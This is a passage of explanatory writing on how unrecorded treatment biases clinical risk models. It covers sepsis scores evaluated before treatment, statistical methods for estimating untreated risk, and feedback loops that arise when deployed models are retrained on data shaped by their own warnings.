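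Treatment can still affect the comparisons. An experienced doctor may know that patients with a certain blood result usually do well, but forget that this is because they receive dialysis. Doctors should therefore be asked which patients would be worse off without treatment. Guidelines can also make a grade depend on what clinicians did. The sepsis grades, for example, relied partly on whether a doctor had written "sepsis" in the notes and whether the patient had received enough fluid.

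The smoothness penalty could also reintroduce bias from treatment. If an unrecorded treatment often moves patients quickly from a dangerous state to a safe one, the penalty pulls the two states' scores closer together. This did no visible harm in the simulation, where treatment worked instantly, but a developer should check for it by varying λS.

The method produces scores that rank patients by risk but aren't probabilities. A patient who scores 2 is at higher risk than one who scores 1, but not necessarily at twice the risk, and the scores can't show how many patients out of 100 will end up in hospital. A programme therefore can't use them to apply a rule such as "visit everyone above 20%". Converting the scores to probabilities would mean fitting them to recorded outcomes, which would bring back the effect of the unrecorded care.

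The scores also reflect the beliefs of the experts who supplied the pairs, including any mistakes they share. A pairwise model is therefore much less likely than a model trained on outcomes to reveal a danger that doctors have overlooked.

Dyagilev and Saria consider it unrealistic to get thousands of paired comparisons from experts where no guideline exists, but they report that about 150 were enough to match APACHE and SOFA at judging the severity of sepsis. At a minute each, 150 comparisons would take one clinician two and a half hours.

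### Testing sepsis scores before treatment begins

Excluding data recorded after treatment begins can also change how a finished model performs in a test. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a model this way. The model came from Epic, a large maker of hospital record software. It gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient is on antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so the score may reflect that suspicion.

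The study used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis developed in 3,766 of them. The first sign that staff suspected sepsis could be an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, that sign came before the patient met the formal definition. The study then took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off points.

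| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last AUC is no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the team suspects some of the model's inputs encode doctors' suspicions. Epic replies in the same article that hospitals using the model in other ways have published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

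Reliance on doctors' orders probably explains only part of the fall in AUC for Epic's model. Less information is available earlier in a stay, and the median number of orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the definition. The researchers built a simple comparison model that used no orders, only data such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the fall in Epic's model may be due to something other than doctors' orders.

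Using each patient's highest score may also have made both models look worse. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within about five hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. A patient who stays for days without an order that signals clinical suspicion has many more chances to get one high score.

The choice of label also affects these figures. In a later study in *JAMA Network Open*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi tested a sepsis model trained on a hospital's own data. Its accuracy and warning time varied considerably with the definition of sepsis, and it raised many false alarms.

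Kamran and colleagues' cut-off removes treatment from the inputs but not from the labels. If a patient gets antibiotics early and never develops sepsis, an alert about her counts as a false alarm, even if the antibiotics prevented it. This may explain some of the 95% of alerts that seemed wrong. Henry and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving such patients out of their test. Both approaches rely on the time of an order, but a worried nurse may start checking on a patient more often without one.

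## Estimating untreated risk when the treatment is unknown or partly known

A developer can also keep the recorded outcomes, estimate how much treatment lowered the risk, and add that amount back. Statisticians have good methods for this when the records show who got the treatment and when. If the records show only some of the treatments, the developer needs outside information, such as the share of visits that workers log. With no treatment data at all, she can calculate bounds on the untreated risk or use a treatment effect estimated in a trial.

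### Predictions for a stated treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model meant to guide a treatment decision should estimate the risk under each option, which they call prediction under interventions. For the patient described earlier who has begun to miss doses, such a model would estimate a risk of 50% without a visit and 10% with one. Sometimes one of the two estimates is enough. A patient whose risk is very low without treatment may not need it, however well it works.

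Adding treatment to an ordinary model as an input and switching it from "yes" to "no" doesn't reliably estimate untreated risk. One reason is that doctors prescribe treatments to people with worse histories, as with the blood pressure pills in PREDICT. Another is that the model may include other inputs that are affected by the treatment, or by a habit such as smoking. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a model built on records of more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of Covid-19. The model's inputs included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so those inputs probably accounted for part of smoking's harm. The model's developers had warned against interpreting its results as cause and effect, but France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

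### No treatment now, or none at all

Anyone predicting untreated risk also has to specify how long the patient goes without treatment. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, distinguish the risk if a drug isn't started today from the risk if it is never started during follow-up. Because of the treatment drop-in described earlier, a model trained on people who weren't taking statins on the first day estimates only the first of these risks.

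The risk with no statin for the whole ten years is harder to estimate, because cholesterol readings during follow-up reflect earlier treatment and also prompt later treatment. If the developer excludes everyone who starts a statin, the remaining patients are mostly people whose cholesterol stayed low. Using the later readings as inputs would hide the benefit that statins bring by lowering cholesterol, and those readings aren't available when the prediction is made.

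Sperrin and colleagues solve this with inverse probability weighting, repeated for each period of follow-up. Suppose cholesterol rises over a year in 20 of 100 patients who looked alike at the start. Doctors give statins to 12 of those 20 (60%) and to 8 of the other 80 (10%), so 20 patients are treated in total.

| | Patients | Still untreated | Weight | Untreated after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
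| Cholesterol rose | 20 | 8 | 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 | 16 |
| Cholesterol didn't rise | 80 | 72 | 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89 | 64 |

The weight is the chance of staying untreated given only the facts from the first day (80%), divided by the chance given the latest readings as well (40% or 90%). Weighting raises the share of untreated patients whose cholesterol had risen from 10% to 20%, the same as in the whole group. Over several years, the developer multiplies each patient's yearly ratios together. She then fits a model to the weighted data, using the first-day facts and each year's treatment as inputs, and predicts risk with every year's treatment set to "no".

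In one simulation, half of the patients were on treatment at each of two times. The researchers counted how many patients each model would put above a 40% treatment threshold.

| Model | Patients above the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Trained on patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Uses treatment at the start as an input | 15.1% |
| Weighted for treatment at both times | 29.2% |

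The simulated doctors had no hidden reasons for treating anyone, so weighting had all the information it needed.

Sperrin and colleagues also used the records of 2,974,812 people in England who weren't taking statins at the start. At the usual 10% risk threshold, 26.2% of them would qualify for a statin under the weighted model, compared with 22.6% under a model that ignored later statin use. Statins probably explain only a small part of this gap, because fewer than 6% of the patients started one and the weighted model estimated that statins cut the odds of cardiovascular disease by about 10%. Adding back the risk that statins removed should therefore barely change the scores. Much of the remaining gap may come from the weights also correcting for people who left the database early, which the other model did not do.

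Another standard method, the g-formula, simulates what would have happened without treatment. Zugna and colleagues used it for the men with prostate cancer in Turin. From the real data, they estimated each man's monthly chance of the cancer spreading and of dying from something else, depending on whether he had had surgery. They then simulated about 7,000 men who never had surgery and built a risk model on the simulated data.

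### Three methods on the same New Zealand patients

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of predicting cardiovascular risk after a change in treatment or habits, using data on 453,451 people from the PREDICT cohort. The simplest was to change an input in the ordinary model, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". Two others multiplied the ordinary model's score by the relative risk, which is the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it. One estimated the relative risk from the same records by weighting, and the other took it from published studies.

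| Change | Median five-year risk before | Range of estimates after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A smoker quits | 3.9% | 2.5–2.8% |
| High blood pressure falls without drugs | 4.9% | 3.2–4.5% |
| High cholesterol falls without drugs | 3.1% | 2.2–2.8% |

The two methods gave roughly similar estimates for smoking. For lower blood pressure, the estimated risk was 3.2% using the published effect and 4.5% using weighting, so the estimated benefit was about four times as large using the published effect.

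Published research found that blood pressure drugs reduce risk by 27%, but both methods that relied on the New Zealand records estimated that starting the drugs raised the risk. Lin and colleagues call this implausible and conclude that the data almost certainly lacked some of the reasons for treatment. Weighting also made cholesterol-lowering drugs look harmful, although published studies show that statins cut major cardiovascular events by about 25%. Knowing who was treated was not enough to estimate these effects reliably, even in good records linked to national data on dispensed medicines.

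All three methods took the ordinary PREDICT score as the risk without the intervention. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is the risk under usual care, since many people started treatment during follow-up. The same assumption would understate the value of visits in the earlier two-group example. Group A has an observed risk of 16%, and a visit cuts risk by 75%, so the developer would estimate a risk of 4% with a visit and a benefit of 12 percentage points. The correct risks are 40% without a visit and 10% with one, a benefit of 30 points.

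### Showing the expected treatment next to the score

A developer who can't estimate untreated risk can at least show what care a low score depends on. In *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions*, Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network to predict both death and 13 treatments, such as transfusion and ventilation. The study used data from the first 24 hours of 18,335 intensive care stays.

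For some patients, the network predicted a low risk of death but a high chance of needing a lot of treatment. A clinical review found that these patients were recovering from heart surgery. Two of them were men in their eighties with risk scores in the lowest tenth. The network predicted that one of the two would need a transfusion and drugs to raise his blood pressure, and he later did.

A doctor who saw both predictions would have a reason not to cut back this man's care, though the researchers had not yet tested the display with doctors. The predictions don't show how much each treatment lowers the risk, and even a very likely treatment can make little difference.

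### Limits on the answer when nobody logged the treatment

All of these methods require the developer to observe the treatment. Without a treatment column, she has only the observed risk μ, some medical knowledge, and whatever staff can tell her about π, the share of patients they helped.

Suppose that help never makes a patient worse. The untreated risk is then at least as high as the observed risk. It can exceed the observed risk by at most π, because withdrawing help can harm only the patients who were getting it:

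μ ≤ p0 ≤ min(1, μ + π)

In group A, μ is 16% and π is 80%, so the untreated risk is between 16% and 96%. The upper limit is the extreme case where all 160 hospital stays were among the 200 unvisited patients, and all 800 visited patients would have gone into hospital without a visit. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) reviews more general limits of this kind. If a treatment can change outcomes in only one direction, researchers can get informative limits without assumptions about which treatments are missing.

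The range narrows if workers chose whom to visit without regard to risk within the group. The 200 unvisited patients are then typical of group A. Even if they had all 160 of the hospital stays, their risk would be 160 in 200:

p0 ≤ μ/(1 − π)

This gives a range of 16% to 80%, still too wide to be useful. In group B, where workers visited only 5% of patients, the same assumptions put the untreated risk between 19.25% and 20.3%. The developer can safely use the score for group B, but she can't tell whether group A is at higher or lower risk.

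A staff shortage can provide more information, even when no visits were recorded, if it changes who gets treated and doesn't affect the outcome in any other way. Such a factor is called an instrument. With an instrument, the method in *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (2021) can set limits on the share of people whose treatment changed, even when treatment data are missing for everyone. *Partial Identification of Marginal Treatment Effects With Discrete Instruments and Misreported Treatment* (Acerenza, 2021) derives related limits for the effect of food stamps on health, where people may misreport whether they receive them.

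In the earlier example, hospital stays in group A rose from 16% to 28% in a month with half the visits. If the shortage affected patients only by cancelling visits, at least 12% of them must have lost one, because nobody else's outcome could have changed. The average benefit of a visit to the patients who lost one is 12 points divided by their share of the group, so it is between 12 and 100 points. If staff can establish that 40% of patients lost a visit, the benefit is 30 points. That figure applies only to the patients who lost visits, who may differ from those who kept theirs.

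### Borrowing the effect from a trial

Suppose a trial has found that a visit multiplies the risk of a hospital stay by r. Visited patients then have a risk of r × p0, so

μ = (1 − π) × p0 + π × r × p0

and therefore

p0 = μ/(1 − π(1 − r))

For group A, with r = 0.25, this gives 0.16/0.4, or 40%, which is correct. The table shows how the estimate changes when the developer has the wrong value for π or r.

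| Assumed share visited | Untreated risk if r = 0.25 | Untreated risk if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 29% | 23% |
| 80% | 40% | 27% |
| 90% | 49% | 29% |

A rough value of π may still be enough to correct the ranking. Group B's untreated risk is 20%. With r = 0.25, group A's estimated untreated risk is higher than 20% if workers visited more than about 27% of the group.

But the developer needs a separate π for each group. If she knows only that workers made 850 visits among 2,000 patients, she might use 42.5% for everyone. The formula would then raise every score by the same proportion, to about 23% for group A and 28% for group B, and the ranking would still be wrong. A treatment model like the one Loreaux and colleagues built could supply π for each kind of patient if a similar programme elsewhere logged its visits and its workers chose patients in the same way.

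r has to come from a comparison between visits and no visits. None of the tuberculosis trials described earlier made that comparison, so nobody has an r for Mumbai. If some patients in a trial's comparison group also got visits, r will be too close to 1, and the estimate of untreated risk will be too low. Sperrin and colleagues mention an earlier method that similarly uses outside estimates to adjust the results of a trial whose patients started other treatments. It avoids relying on staff's choices of whom to treat, but it assumes that the effect is the same in both settings.

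### When staff visit the sicker patients in a group

The trial-based formula also assumes that the visited patients were typical of their group. This assumption fails in the earlier example of patients who live alone, because workers visited more of the riskier half of group A.

| | Patients | Untreated risk | Hospital stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live alone, visited | 500 | 60% | 75 |
| Live with others, visited | 300 | 20% | 15 |
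| Live with others, not visited | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The observed risk is 13%, and the formula gives 0.13/0.4, or 32.5%. The true untreated risk is 40%. The correct equation contains q, the untreated risk of the patients who got visits:

p0 = μ + π(1 − r)q

The formula assumes that q equals p0. Here q is 45% because workers were good at finding the patients in danger, so the formula underestimates the untreated risk. It would have overestimated the risk if workers had mostly visited easy-to-reach, lower-risk people. The upper limit of μ/(1 − π) can fail for the same reason, but the wider limit of μ + π still holds.

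Splitting the group by recorded signs of illness should reduce this error, but may not remove it. Kottler and Cochran (2026), in *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research*, study how to use such signs when doctors respond to something the record doesn't fully capture. Their example is the decision to admit older people with chest pain to hospital. A doctor at the bedside sees more of how ill a patient is than vital signs show.

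They show that adjusting directly for these signs generally leaves some bias. The bias is larger if the hidden part of the illness strongly affects the outcome, and if treated patients are still sicker than untreated patients with the same readings. They propose instead combining several signs into an estimate of the underlying illness and using that estimate as an input. This method requires a record of who was treated, so a developer can't apply it directly to unlogged visits.

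### Correcting an imperfect sign of treatment

The developer may have evidence suggesting that a visit took place. Suppose workers often phone before they visit, and the phone log contains calls to 70% of the patients in group A who got a visit and 10% of those who didn't.

| | Patients | Hospital stays | Apparent risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call in the log | 580 | 64 | 11% |
| No call in the log | 420 | 96 | 23% |

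If the developer treats the log as a record of visits, she will estimate the untreated risk at 23%. If she knows the two error rates, she can work out how many patients really got a visit:

visited = (patients with a call − 0.1 × all patients)/(0.7 − 0.1)

For the whole group, this is (580 − 100)/0.6, or 800. For the 160 patients who went into hospital, it is (64 − 16)/0.6, or 80. That leaves 200 patients without a visit, 80 of whom went into hospital, so the untreated risk is 40%.

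The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the developer assumes that the log catches 80% of visits instead of 70%, she will get 29%. The rates must also be the same for patients who went into hospital and those who didn't. If workers phoned the sickest patients more often, so that the log caught 90% of visits to people who later went into hospital, the original calculation would give 31%. Even a perfect correction recovers only the missing treatment column, so the developer still has to account for why staff chose certain patients for treatment.

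### Checking a sample of patients

She could find out the error rates by asking a random sample of patients whether they had a visit. If she asks 200 patients from group A, about 160 will have had a visit and 40 will not. About 16 of those 40 will have gone into hospital, which again gives 40%. But with only 40 unvisited patients, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

*Flexible and Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects with Error-Prone Exposures* (2024) describes a way to make a checked sample more precise by using the unchecked data as well. The method is called control variates. In its basic form, the developer makes three estimates of the effect, one from the corrected records in the sample, one from the faulty records of the same people, and one from the faulty records of everyone. She then calculates

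final estimate = corrected estimate − b × (faulty estimate in the sample − faulty estimate for everyone)

In a random sample, both faulty estimates have the same bias on average, so the difference between them reflects how unusual the sample happens to be. The constant b sets how much of that difference to remove. (The paper also handles samples that researchers chose by patients' characteristics.)

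The researchers tested the method on 4,217 patients of an HIV clinic, where staff had checked every record. One important indicator had a false positive rate of 42% and a false negative rate of 3%. Ignoring the errors biased the estimated effect by about 50%. Because every record had been checked, the researchers could simulate checking only some of them. Their method was about 20% more efficient than using the checked records alone, which is roughly like checking a fifth more records. That is useful when each check requires a phone call to a patient, but some records must still be checked.

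### Entries that prove a visit and blanks that prove nothing

In many visit logs, an entry reliably shows that a visit took place, but a blank could mean that no visit took place or that one did but nobody logged it. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of data positive and unlabelled. *PUATE* (Kato, Kozai and Inokuchi, 2025) shows how to estimate a treatment's effect from it.

The logged visits give the treated risk, p1. The patients with blanks are a mixture, and if g is the share of them who really got a visit,

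p0 = (risk among the blanks − g × p1)/(1 − g)

In the first example of a partial log, workers visited 90 of 100 patients and logged 40 of the visits. Four of the 40 logged patients went into hospital, so p1 is 10%. The other 60 patients had blanks in the log, and there were 10 hospital stays among them. If the developer knows that 50 of these 60 were visited, she can expect them to account for 5 of the stays, at the same 10% rate. The 10 unvisited patients had the remaining 5 stays, so the untreated risk is 50%, compared with the 17% obtained by treating every blank as "no visit".

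The hard part is estimating g, the share of visits that workers log. Suppose workers always visit patients in the week after they leave hospital, and the log shows a visit for 44% of those patients. Then g is 44% for these visits. If workers log all other visits at the same rate, 40 logged visits mean about 90 actual visits. A small error in g can change the result a lot.

| Assumed logging rate | Implied visits | Untreated risk |
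| --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | 95 | 94% |
| 44.4% (correct) | 90 | 50% |
| 50% | 80 | 30% |

The estimate is this unstable because so few patients went without a visit. The same error would matter much less if workers had visited only half of the patients.

Kato and colleagues assume that whether a treated patient's visit is logged doesn't depend on the patient's characteristics. The evidence on unrecorded care makes this doubtful for a whole programme, since logging varied widely between sites and between workers, but the assumption may be reasonable within one clinic. They also assume that the recorded facts account for everything that affects both the outcome and either treatment or logging. For every kind of patient, the data must include some who had a logged visit and some who had no visit.

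This last condition conflicts with the usual way of finding the logging rate. A group that workers always visit is ideal for learning how often they record visits, but it contains no unvisited patients, so the method can't estimate that group's untreated risk.

In simulations with 3,000 people and a true effect of 3, the preferred method had an average error of 0.00 when given the correct g, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time. When g was estimated from the data, the average error was 0.12, and the intervals contained the true effect 78% of the time. Part of this error may be because the method used to estimate g works best when some people are almost certain to get the treatment, and nobody in the simulation had a chance above 90%. The preferred method can tolerate some mistakes in its other parts, but not in g.

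They suggest using a second dataset that records who got the treatment, even if it has no outcomes. A programme could collect this by having workers tally every visit for a few weeks. The developer wouldn't have to wait to see who went into hospital, as long as workers chose patients the same way during the tally as before.

### Treatments hidden for everyone

A developer may have two imperfect indicators of whether a visit happened and no way to check either. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that two such indicators can be enough to estimate the effect of an unobserved treatment. One, the surrogate, has to be an attempt to measure the treatment, such as a patient's report of whether a worker came. The other, the proxy, only has to be associated with the treatment, as a call in the phone log might be.

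For a single group of patients, the unknowns are the share who got the treatment and the rates of the outcome and each sign among treated and untreated patients. One sign isn't enough, because it adds two independent numbers to the data but also two unknowns. A second sign adds four more numbers and only two more unknowns.

| Signs of treatment | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- |
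| None | 1 | 3 |
| One | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 7 | 7 |

With no signs, the developer has only μ, and many combinations of π, p0 and p1 fit it. With two signs, she has as many equations as unknowns, but the equations have two solutions because swapping the labels "treated" and "untreated" fits the data equally well. If the surrogate is better than a random guess, she can tell which group was treated.

To write these equations, Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen assume that the outcome and the two signs are unrelated to one another given the true treatment and the recorded facts. The treatment must also affect the outcome, so the method is unreliable if the visits do nothing. As when every treatment is recorded, staff must not have chosen patients for unrecorded reasons that affect the outcome.

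In simulations that met these conditions, the surrogate matched the true treatment about 82% of the time. Using the surrogate in place of the true treatment gave an effect estimate that was off by about 12.5 percentage points. The new method's estimate was off by less than one point on average, even with 500 people.

The researchers also estimated how much Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. They treated the disease as hidden because doctors can misdiagnose it. As signs of the disease, they used two parts of a short cognitive test, one on recalling three objects and the other on knowing the time and place. Among 1,172 people, they estimated a loss of 1,652 cubic millimetres for women and 1,345 for men. An ordinary regression based on the diagnosis gave 1,162 and 971.

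The larger figures are plausible, since errors in a diagnosis often make its effect look smaller. But people with advanced disease probably do worse on both parts of the test and have a smaller hippocampus. The two signs and the outcome would then be related even among people who all have the disease, which would violate the method's assumptions.

Home visits could cause a similar problem. A careful worker may phone more patients, and her patients may also remember her visits better. The two signs would then agree partly because the worker was careful. The equations separate patients into two hidden groups, but nothing in the data guarantees that these are the visited and the unvisited. The groups could partly reflect whether patients had a careful or careless worker. The developer would then mistake the difference between workers for the effect of a visit.

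## When the model's own warnings trigger unrecorded care

In the earlier examples, staff were helping patients before anyone built a model. Once staff can see risk scores, they have a new reason to help particular patients. If they don't log that help, later records will make correct warnings look like errors.

### From a correct warning to a missed patient

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of a hospital stay for each of 100 patients, which is correct if they get no extra care. The programme calls everyone who scores at least 20%, but nobody logs the calls. The calls halve the risk, so 15 of the 100 go into hospital.

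At the end of the year, an analyst compares the 30 predicted hospital stays with the 15 in the records. The model seems to predict twice as many as occur, so she retrains it on the year's data. The new version gives patients like these a score of 15%, and staff stop calling them.

| Year | Score | Calls | Predicted stays | Actual stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 30 | 15 |
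| 2 | 15% | No | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 30 | 15 |

Each version of the model fits its training data perfectly, but its predictions are off by a factor of two once staff act on them. Adding each year's records to the old ones only delays the problem. If the original data had 30 stays among 100 patients, the score would fall to 22.5% after one year of calls, 20% after two and about 19% after three, at which point the calls would stop.

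The analyst was following ordinary advice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* notes that developers increasingly accept the need for regular updates, because patients and treatments change. It also warns that deploying a model can invalidate its predictions by preventing events. The analyst can't tell from the outcomes alone whether her patients have become healthier or her colleagues' phone calls have prevented events.

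Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* that the more effective a model and the resulting care are, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They say refitting may not be the best response, and recommend building interventions into the model and monitoring its performance closely. Interventions must be recorded before they can be built into the model.

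### What repeated retraining does to a score

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyze repeated retraining of a risk model in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In each round, staff see a score and act on it, and developers then train the next score on the patients' original data and their later outcomes. The first score estimates risk without a model in use, but every later score estimates risk given that staff saw the previous one.

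If h(z) is the risk that remains after staff respond to a score of z, then

next score = h(current score)

The researchers assume that a higher score leads to more help, so h slopes downwards and a high score tends to produce a low one in the next round. The score stays the same from one round to the next at exactly one value. If h has a slope of −1 or steeper there, the scores eventually alternate between two other values, unless they start exactly at that point. If staff respond gently enough, the scores settle at the single value.

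Both can happen under the same policy. Suppose staff cut each patient's risk by a percentage equal to twice her score, up to 80%. A score of 30% then leads to a 60% cut.

| Version of the model | Patient with 30% untreated risk | Patient with 60% untreated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 23% | 46% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 20% | 46% |
| 6 | 18% | 12% |

The first patient's score approaches 19%. At that score, staff cut her risk by about 38%, from 30% to 19%. The score then matches her risk after the care it triggers, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but she gets less help than she did under the first version. The second patient's score never settles. Version 2 doesn't distinguish between the two patients, and version 4 gives the one in more danger the lower score.

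Liley and colleagues also prove that a better training method can appear to perform worse once staff respond to scores, so a hospital might reject a real improvement. These results are mathematical and assume a simplified process in which each model learns only from the latest round, so they don't establish how often such effects occur in practice.

### A simulation with intensive care records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the loop using data on 130,000 patients from hospitals in Boston and New York. For one test, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods. They trained a model on the first period to predict death and assumed that doctors used it in the second. For a chosen share of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, they changed the label from "died" to "survived". They then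 retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold always set to catch 90% of deaths, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the example of the 100 patients. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, the loss of specificity after one retraining ranged from 9% to 39%.

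The fall in specificity looks too large for prevented deaths alone to explain. Among 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, only four or five labels change if 5% of the warnings work. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of the warnings worked, and only a little further, to 0.41, when 50% did.

The researchers also assumed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe, and changed those patients' labels from "survived" to "died". In the same 1,000 patients, that adds about four deaths among those with low scores. To catch 90% of all deaths, the model then needs a much lower threshold, which produces many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining does damage even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

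A model can also affect the training data for a different model. If a warning leads doctors to prevent kidney failure, they may also prevent a death that would have followed. In the New York data, 404 of 1,074 deaths came within 72 hours of acute kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data used to train a new mortality model. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

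The researchers then simulated the use of two models at once. They counted a prediction as invalid if doctors had already changed the patient's care because of the other model. When doctors acted on 75% of correct warnings, about a quarter of the 23,053 kidney predictions became invalid. Many of these would presumably still have been right, so the figure is best read as a count of predictions that need recalculating.

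The researchers tried two corrections when retraining the model. One added an input showing whether doctors had acted on a prediction for that patient, and the other removed those patients from the data. Neither fully restored performance, and both require knowing when doctors acted. Without that record, a developer may have to exclude the data of every patient the model flagged. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking which patients' care a prediction has influenced.

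### Scotland's emergency-admission score

This loop could occur on a national scale in Scotland, where the SPARRA score estimates each person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. The third version came into use in 2012–13, and Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population. General practitioners can see their patients' scores and use them to plan care.

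Liley, Bohner and colleagues built the fourth version from the 2013–2018 records of 4.8 million people (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2021). Doctors could see the third version's scores throughout that time. If they used a score to keep someone out of hospital, that person appeared in the new model's training data as a patient who stayed well.

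This could also make the new version look better than it is when compared with the old one. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more in the fourth version's group went into hospital or died. The fourth version's better methods may explain the whole difference. But if doctors had been helping the people the third version ranked highest, some of its apparent false alarms were people who would have gone into hospital or died without that help.

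The effect on any one score is probably modest. The researchers assume, for a separate calculation, that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable. If that is right, even preventing every avoidable admission would lower a 50% risk only to 40%.

They also trained a test version on data from 2014 and found that it predicted just as well in 2017. That is good evidence of stability under the existing arrangements, but it doesn't test the feedback loop, because doctors never saw the test version's scores and the third version stayed in use throughout. When the fourth version replaces it, some people whom doctors noticed because of the old scores may drop down the list.

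### A harmful model can look better after deployment

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows why a hospital can miss such problems even if it tracks the model's AUC, using the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Doctors want to spare patients the side effects if treatment won't help, so they build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. They then treat only patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctors stop treating the people who would benefit most.

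With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model looks more accurate because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

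Acting on a model's warnings can also make the model look worse than it is. Suppose our model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a hospital stay and another 100 a 15% risk. Without intervention, its AUC would be 0.61. Staff call the first group and halve their risk, which prevents 15 hospital stays. Both groups now have 15 stays, and the AUC falls to 0.50. A safety committee that saw only this figure might withdraw the model, even though its warnings prompted the calls.

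The researchers give a table for working out from the change in AUC whether a model did harm. Using the table requires knowing whether everyone or nobody got the treatment before deployment, and a hospital with unrecorded care doesn't know this. The proofs also cover only models with a single yes-or-no input. For new models, the researchers recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the scores and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other things may have changed at the same time.

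### Monitoring only the patients who got standard care

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking a deployed model of untreated risk by following only patients who received standard care, because extra treatment hasn't changed those patients' outcomes.

Untreated patients aren't typical, because doctors treat most of the people with high scores. The mix of untreated patients also shifts as doctors come to trust the model more or less, so an overall measure such as the AUC can change even if the model is as good as ever. The researchers instead check calibration among untreated patients with similar scores, which doesn't depend on how many such patients there are.

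This works under either of two conditions. The first is exchangeability, meaning that among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also use other recorded facts, the check can account for them.

Under the second condition, doctors can act on information missing from the data, as long as the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose patients who score 30% have a 30% untreated risk, but doctors spot and treat the sicker ones, leaving an untreated group with a 20% risk. If the rate in that group later rises to 26%, and doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way, the untreated risk for everyone with that score has risen by 6 points. The method can detect this change, although it can't show that the original 30% was correct.

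The researchers monitor the model with a running total. If the model gives an untreated patient a 30% risk, the total rises by 0.7 if she has the outcome and falls by 0.3 if she doesn't. A correct model's total stays around zero. The researchers look for the largest drift since any earlier date, so a long period of accurate predictions can't mask a recent failure. They set the alarm limit by simulating outcomes from a model that hasn't changed.

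The researchers tested this on 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients who had at least two anti-nausea drugs as receiving extra care. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and started monitoring in December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, and the change appeared from the chart to have begun in May. Possible causes include new rules for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients during the pandemic, and the effects of Covid-19 on patients' health.

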